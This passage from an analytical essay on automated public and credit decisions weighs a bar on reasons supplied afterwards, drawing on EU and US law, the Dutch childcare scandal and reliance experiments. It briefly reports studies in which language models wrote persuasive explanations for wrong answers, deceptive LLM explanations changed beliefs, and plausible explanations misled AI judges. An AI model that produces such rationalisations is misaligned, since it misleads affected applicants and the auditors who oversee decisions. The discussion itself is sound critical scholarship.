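The logging duties are among the requirements for high-risk systems, so they apply to a benefits system from December 2027. The start date for Article 86 is less certain. The original Act set it at 2 August 2026, and the article is in a separate chapter from the requirements that the EU postponed. But Article 86 covers only decisions that rely on high-risk systems, so an agency might argue that nobody can use it until the rules for those systems apply. Until a court or the Commission settles this, Article 15 of the GDPR is the safer basis for a request, at least where no human made the decision.

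Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the 2026 changes "more cosmetic than real" and says they only give Brussels more time. Raposo objects that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are still excessive. For someone refused a benefit, the delay means that the organisation will have to start keeping logs 16 months later than planned.

### Credit refusals in the United States

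American lenders must give each refused applicant specific reasons without waiting for a lawsuit, a duty that neither *Chenery* nor the GDPR imposes in the same form. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, generally require a lender to notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a completed application. The notice must either state the principal reasons for a refusal or tell the applicant how to request them. A statement that the applicant failed to reach the required score or meet the lender's internal standards is not enough.

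The official commentary on Regulation B requires the reasons a lender gives to describe accurately the factors it actually considered or scored. The lender must disclose every principal reason, such as "age of automobile" in the commentary's example, even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with creditworthiness. A lender therefore may not rationalise a decision by replacing a strange reason with a more respectable one.

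The required explanation can still contain very little detail. The lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short. Selbst and Barocas (2018) argue in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* that credit laws and the GDPR focus on making decision rules understandable, whereas people also need to judge whether the rules are defensible. An applicant who learns that the age of their car counted against them still does not know whether it should have. Selbst and Barocas therefore want access to records of how developers built a model and which alternatives they rejected.

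If an application is incomplete, Regulation B also lets the lender send the applicant a notice that specifies what is missing and sets a reasonable deadline for supplying it. A lender that received the housing applicant's file could therefore ask for the blank date before deciding. It may instead refuse the application and give incompleteness as the reason, which would still tell the applicant what to correct.

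Identifying the principal reasons requires a method, and the commentary accepts more than one. A lender may look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of those who only just passed, or below the average of all applicants. The two methods can produce different reasons, as in this invented example:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
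|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 30 | 32 |
| Credit history | 15 | 18 | 30 |
| Time in current job | 10 | 15 | 16 |

Compared with applicants who narrowly passed, the applicant lost most on income (10 points) and time in the job (5). Compared with all applicants, the biggest losses were on credit history (15 points) and income (12). A notice with two reasons would therefore include credit history only under the second method. Both notices would accurately name factors that the lender scored. Regulation B requires faithful reasons but, like the Shapley methods, allows a choice of comparison.

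Applicants receive the reasons but not the scoring system, so they can rarely check whether another factor mattered more. They can sue, and a court can order the lender to produce evidence. Regulators can examine the lender's files, which it must generally keep for 25 months after notifying a consumer of the decision. To test the reasons properly, regulators would also need the version of the model that made the decision.

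The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that writes Regulation B, has applied these rules to algorithms in two circulars. In 2022, it stated that lenders must give specific and accurate reasons even if their models are too complex for them to understand. In 2023, it added that a lender may not pick the closest item from the bureau's sample list of reasons if that item does not reflect the actual reason. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so anyone relying on either circular would need to check that it is still in force. The duty to state the principal reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, so it does not depend on the circulars.

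## Should systems be barred from supplying reasons afterwards?

American courts already stop federal agencies from defending a decision with a reason they thought of later. A legislature could extend that restriction to every organisation that automates decisions, including banks and employers.

Taken literally, a ban on late reasons would stop the housing agency from telling the applicant what its engineer discovered a week after the refusal, even though that account is true and the applicant needs it. Under a workable bar, an organisation would still have to disclose anything it later learned about the cause of a decision, but it could defend the decision only with reasons that its staff or software had recorded by the time it was made.

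### The case for a bar

A false reason can waste an appeal. The housing applicant might use up the time allowed for appealing by collecting proof of bank transfers, when a move-in date would have been enough. Babic and Cohen (2023) argue in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”* that methods such as LIME and SHAP are prone to this failure. Several explanations can fit the same decision, so the one a person receives is a poor guide to what they should change. Babic and Cohen also call the methods "insincere-by-design", because the methods are presented as giving the actual reasons behind a decision but supply an approximation made afterwards. They add that without the actual reasons, nobody can tell whether blame is appropriate. They prefer models simple enough to read, and accept that these will sometimes be less accurate.

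Their criticism is strongest when an organisation presents the approximation as the cause of the decision, and weaker when an auditor has confirmed the reason by changing the file and rerunning the model.

Reasons supplied afterwards can also hide faults from the organisation. If every odd refusal comes with a plausible reason, neither the caseworkers nor their managers will learn that the model reacts to blank dates. *Escaping the “Interpreter’s Trap”*, which introduces a case study of the COMPAS risk tool, describes how explainable AI "launders uncertainty into justification". The housing letter did something similar by making the refusal look certain when the file left open whether the applicant qualified.

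Eidelson (2021), in *Reasoned Explanation and Political Accountability in the Roberts Court*, offers a political argument. Voters, journalists and legislators can make officials pay for an unpopular decision only if they know why the officials made it. Eidelson reads the Supreme Court's rulings on DACA and the census question as attempts to protect this process from three kinds of explanation:

- A *post hoc* explanation comes too late for the public to respond fully.
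- In a *buck-passing* explanation, officials say that the law forced them to do something they could have chosen not to do.
- A *pretextual* explanation hides the real motive.

The housing letter has elements of all three. The agency wrote the reason after the refusal, and the income limit it cited was not the real cause. Citing the limit also shifts responsibility from the agency, which chose the model, to whoever wrote the benefit rules.

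Eidelson represented some of the parties challenging the end of DACA. He considers several objections, including the burden on agencies and doubts about whether the approach works, and accepts that some are serious. Both of his cases involved national policies already in the news. A minister will not lose votes over one refused housing claim, so the argument applies mainly to patterns across many claims.

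### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

Through much of the 2010s, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning algorithm to pick out claims for daycare subsidies to check for fraud. Cofone (2026) writes in *Public Institutions Can’t Outsource Their Reasoning* that the algorithm gave higher risk scores to families with certain characteristics, including dual nationality. The civil servants who reviewed flagged claims received no information about why the system had assigned a score. The scandal involved false accusations against more than 26,000 families and eventually led the Dutch government to resign. Cofone argues that courts and agencies still have a duty to defend the reasoning behind their decisions when they use AI, and that AI sometimes makes this duty harder to fulfil.

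The authorities told one parent, Roger Derikx, to repay €68,000. According to EUobserver's *Computer says No*, they repossessed his car and took 40% of his salary for years, but never told him why he had to return benefits he was entitled to.

The scandal supports a duty to give true reasons more than a bar on late ones. Derikx received no reason, and a bar that led agencies to say nothing would leave people in the same position. But a reviewer who knew only that a claim had a high score would have been guessing at the reasons for it.

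### When the decision is right anyway

Opponents of a bar can argue that it focuses on the wrong question. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) distinguishes *motivating* reasons, which move someone to act, from *normative* reasons, which count in favour of an act. In one of its examples, John gives blood because the blood service will test it for a disease he fears he has. This reason explains the donation but does not justify it, since he could have gone to his doctor without putting anyone else at risk.

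They argue that people subject to automated decisions have a right to a justification, not an explanation. If an algorithm places a patient low in the queue for a kidney, the hospital should be able to defend that decision with reasons such as need, the likely success of the transplant and equal treatment. Two of the three authors wrote the earlier attack on post hoc explanations, but the positions are consistent, because an organisation that offers a justification does not claim to report what caused the decision and so can offer it afterwards without deceiving anyone.

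Babic and colleagues compare this with an appeal in court. The appeal judge asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, and sets aside any suspicion about what really motivated the decision. The comparison is imperfect because the trial judge gave those reasons with the decision, whereas the housing model produced none to review. Babic and colleagues also concede that evidence of a bribe would matter, so the real cause of a decision can be relevant.

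Another of their examples can be used against their own argument. An algorithm for allocating organs weighs all the right factors but also marks down patients who drive a red sports car. They use the example to show that people can understand an algorithm without trusting it. But people can object to the rule about cars only because they know about it. If the hospital gave each patient a justification based on medical need, drivers of red sports cars might never learn that they had been marked down.

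Even so, the housing letter falls far short of what Babic and colleagues want. They ask for a reliable model whose benefits and harms are ethically acceptable, and checking this usually means examining results across many people. The housing model would fail this test because it accepts some people above the income limit and refuses some below it. Babic and colleagues are also sceptical about letting software produce justifications.

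Sarid and Ben-Zvi (2023), in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State*, argue that explanations matter even when decisions are accurate. They think respecting a person's agency includes giving them adequate reasons, so something of moral value is always lost when officials rely on predictions that nobody can explain. They also fear that people will understand less of public life as such predictions spread. But they accept that the loss may be small and that greater efficiency can outweigh it. Their argument therefore supports a presumption in favour of decisions people can understand, but not an absolute bar on unexplainable ones.

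### The costs of a bar

A bar can force an agency to repeat a correct decision. Suppose a complete file shows an income of €2,400 a month, but the refusal letter cites the wrong paragraph of the rules. Under a strict bar, the agency would have to withdraw the refusal, reconsider the file and refuse again.

*Chenery Unmasked*, an American law article, argues that the Supreme Court should not have made its rule against late reasons categorical, because relying on them is sometimes sensible. It says courts have responded by "cheating on Chenery", which has left the law confused. It adds that judges are free to replace the rule with a more flexible test, because they created it and the constitution does not require it.

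A flexible test suits the €2,400 file, since a fresh decision could not change the result. It is riskier for the original housing file, where the agency asked questions and learned that the extra income was a loan repayment and that the applicant qualified. Someone who read only that file might also have thought a fresh decision was pointless. Courts should therefore excuse an agency from deciding again only if the file was complete and the rule was clear.

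Holding software to a stricter standard than human officials is easier to check and likely to prevent more mistakes, even if it may seem unfair. Officials also give reasons that did not produce their decisions, as the experiments with stockings and swapped photographs suggest. However, an auditor can rerun a saved model on altered files, and cannot do the same with an official. A single model may also apply one hidden pattern to every claim in the country, whereas officials' habits vary.

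The most practical objection to a bar is that organisations might respond by saying less. A letter that reads "refused after an automated assessment" contains no false reason, but it does not help the applicant. A bar would need to come with a duty to give specific reasons, like the one American lenders already have. An organisation whose system could not supply them would have to change the system or let a person decide.

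### Do plausible reasons stop people catching errors?

The case for a bar is stronger if plausible reasons make people less likely to notice mistakes. Ruth Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, using visual puzzles in which people choose the missing piece of a pattern. Of 100 participants, 20 worked alone. Four other groups of 20 saw an AI system's answers to ten puzzles, six right and four wrong. One of these groups saw only the answers, and the others also saw a written explanation, a heatmap of the picture or the estimated probability of each possible answer.

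When the AI system was wrong, participants who read explanations rejected its answer and found the right one 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for those who saw probabilities.

In an earlier version of the paper, called *The Persuasion Paradox*, Cohen and colleagues wrote that explanations "substantially suppress" people's ability to recover from AI errors in these puzzles. The revised version omits this claim because the differences between the four groups narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.055). The groups were also small. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced the answers shown with explanations, while a model called DCNet produced the probabilities, so those two groups probably did not see the same mistakes.

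Overall accuracy differed much less than the correction of errors. With six right answers out of ten, it is

0.6 × (share of right answers accepted) + 0.4 × (share of wrong answers corrected)

This gives 0.6 × 84.2% + 0.4 × 16.2% = 57.0% for explanations and 0.6 × 75.8% + 0.4 × 37.5% = 60.5% for probabilities. The group with explanations corrected fewer wrong answers but offset more than half of that loss by accepting more right ones. The average matters little to someone who was wrongly refused, because they need the official to notice the mistake.

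In another experiment by the same team, 27 people answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI system's answer, and again after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after the AI system's answer and 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation, from 3.61 to 3.81 on a scale of 1 to 5.

The team found the opposite with logic questions from the American law school admission test. Participants who read a language model's explanations corrected 47.5% of its wrong answers, compared with 27.5% for those who saw only the answers, and the differences between the groups were significant. *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (SmarterArticles, 2026) suggests that readers can check a verbal argument against the text, but have to work harder to check a verbal description of a visual pattern.

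By that reasoning, a caseworker with the file open should be good at checking a letter about income. But in the housing case, the caseworker would confirm the letter, because the bank statements do average more than €1,600 and nothing in the file shows that the limit played no part in the refusal.

Other studies found that explanations make people rely more on AI systems. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), participants followed predictions more often when they came with a neutral explanation, although extremely persuasive wording seemed to work less well. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. DHInsights describes a study of physicians in which adding explanations to the AI's predictions did not significantly improve diagnoses, but trained clinicians were much better at resisting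 explanations that conflicted with their own judgement.

The results are more worrying when a language model has to defend an answer someone else chose, as it would if an agency gave it the file and the outcome. *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024) reports that models asked to explain a wrong answer made it look right, often by reframing the question or selecting details. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, found that deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did.

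Whether an explanation leads people to rely on wrong advice may depend on its content. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking, explanations that extracted the relevant evidence and showed how it supported the verdict did not make people rely more on wrong advice. The paper warns, however, that cherry-picked evidence could still be very persuasive. The housing letter cherry-picks by relying on a true figure and leaving out the rest of the file.

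The experiment most similar to a benefits office's work is one on rejections, which Okoone (2026) describes in *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*. Researchers affiliated with Harvard Business School, MIT and the University of Washington asked 228 experienced evaluators to screen nearly 50 entries to an innovation challenge. A language model's recommendations brought their decisions closer to those of a four-person expert panel, but adding written explanations removed the improvement. With explanations, evaluators followed more of the model's recommendations to reject and turned down more entries that the panel wanted to advance. But they had to judge how promising an idea was, and caseworkers who apply a fixed income limit might be harder to sway.

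### Are explained refusals appealed less?

Those experiments studied people who use or review an AI system's advice. None measured whether refused applicants appeal less often when they receive an explanation. Kim and colleagues found that participants asked fewer follow-up questions when an answer came with an explanation. If refused applicants react the same way, letters with plausible explanations would reduce appeals whether or not the explanations were true. But a specific reason can also give someone something to contest, which Derikx did not have.

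A fall in appeals would also be hard to interpret. Suppose an agency refuses 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrongly, and half of the people in each group appeal. New letters then reduce the total from 500 appeals to 200:

| Letters | Appeals by correctly refused people | Appeals by wrongly refused people |
|---|---|---|
| Old letters | 450 | 50 |
| New letters, if faithful | 120 | 80 |
| New letters, if only plausible | 180 | 20 |

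The agency would see the same drop in both cases and might take it as proof that people understood its decisions better. To find out which had happened, it would have to re-examine a random sample of refusals, including those nobody had appealed.

### Two narrower rules

One compromise would let an organisation supply a reason afterwards if it labels the reason as a justification and a responsible person reviews the file afresh and adopts the reason as their own. For example, a letter might state that software refused the claim on 3 March, and that a named official examined it on 20 March and refuses it on the stated ground. Because this is in effect a new decision, the time limit for appealing should restart.

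This would satisfy those who think that people should produce justifications, but the fresh look could easily become a signature. The experiment with the innovation challenge suggests that officials might go along with an explained refusal. They should therefore record their own view of the file before they see the model's result. The review also takes staff time, which an agency may have automated to save. The Dutch government, for example, wants to cut 25,000 civil-service jobs with the help of AI, according to Reid (2026), in *Can AI Replace Government Jobs?*

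The other compromise would bar late reasons only when a file is ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete on a point that matters. The agency would have to return such a file with a question or pass it to an official, but it could still explain decisions on other files afterwards. The argument is that a defective file cannot justify a refusal on the unresolved point, so any sufficient reason has to add something to the file, as in the Colorado study.

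This rule's weakness is that organisations can also rationalise decisions based on complete files. Zhou and Joachims could defend either outcome in most of their court cases, and the nursing candidates in Matton and colleagues' example had no obvious gaps in their descriptions. An agency could obey the rule and still conceal discrimination in the decisions it was free to explain afterwards.

### The housing file under each rule

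The four rules lead to very different outcomes for the housing applicant, whose income figures conflict and whose move-in date is blank.

| Rule | What the applicant receives | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| General bar | A refusal that the agency cannot defend, because the model recorded no reason, and a new decision after an appeal | The applicant may not appeal |
| No bar | A letter that gives "income above the limit" as the reason | The applicant does not learn that a date would have reversed the refusal |
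| Labelled justification after a fresh look | Questions about the date and the incomes, if the official reads the file properly, and then a decision in the official's name | A hurried official may simply confirm the refusal |
| Bar for defective files | The same two questions, before any refusal | The agency may close the file if the applicant does not reply |

Without a bar, the applicant could still win by disputing the letter. Proof of the loan repayments would reduce the countable income to €1,450, and the agency could no longer use the limit to justify the refusal. But this would work only because the invented reason happened to concern a real problem in the file. An applicant with €1,550 on the bank statements and no date is below the limit on both figures, so no true statement about the limit could justify that refusal.

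The general bar gives the applicant a strong position in court but is a slow way to get the benefit. The bar for defective files works best here because it deals with the problem before anyone refuses the claim. The agency could also use labelled justifications for complete files, since an official with all the facts can check the result against the rule. If officials find that the model's results often conflict with the rule, the agency should stop using the model.

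### Could anyone enforce a bar?

A regulator can punish false reasons only if it can identify them. Suppose an agency sends 10,000 letters, 5% of which contain rationalisations. An audit detects 75% of the rationalisations and wrongly flags 10% of the other letters. It would flag 1,325 letters, 375 correctly and 950 wrongly, so only 28% of the flagged letters would contain a rationalisation. The regulator could not fairly fine the agency for any single letter on that evidence.

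Judging the whole system is easier. If *r* is the true share of rationalisations, the audit should flag a share of 0.75*r* + 0.10(1 − *r*), so

*r* = (share flagged − 0.10) / 0.65

If the audit flags 13.25% of letters, correcting for its errors correctly gives 5% as the share containing rationalisations. But the estimate is very sensitive to the error rates assumed for the audit. If it actually flagged 13% of faithful letters, the same result would mean that only about 0.4% of the letters contained rationalisations. This is a serious problem in practice because, as Young reports, measured faithfulness depends heavily on the detection method. A regulator would first have to test its audit on systems built to have known reasons.

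Having a language model read the letters would not be enough either. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) found that plausible explanations can mislead AI models that judge other models' answers.

Rules about when a reason is recorded are easier to enforce than rules about whether it affected the decision. With a log that reveals later changes, a regulator can check whether a reason existed when an agency refused a claim, without having to establish what caused the refusal. But the agency could comply by having a language model write a plausible reason just before each decision, even if that reason had no effect. A general bar would therefore stop late reasons more reliably than false ones.

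The bar on supplying reasons afterwards for defective files is easiest to enforce when ordinary code can find the defect. A regulator could search an agency's records for every refusal with a blank move-in date. The search would miss an applicant who wrote "my brother stays with me", because someone has to read that answer to notice that it is ambiguous. The agency would also have an incentive to classify files with ambiguous answers as complete.

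Regulators will often depend on the people affected to report problems. Blokker (2026), in *Algorithmic Governance, the Dutch Childcare Allowance Scandal*, stresses the importance of legal mobilisation, in which people use the law to press for their rights. They need evidence to do this. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, draws on 168 legal cases to argue that an explanation without access to evidence does not let people contest a decision properly. Someone who learns that their risk score was 0.73 still cannot verify the score, test alternatives or produce counter-evidence. The housing applicant would need to see the log entry that records the blank date and have the right to ask what the model returns when the date is filled in.
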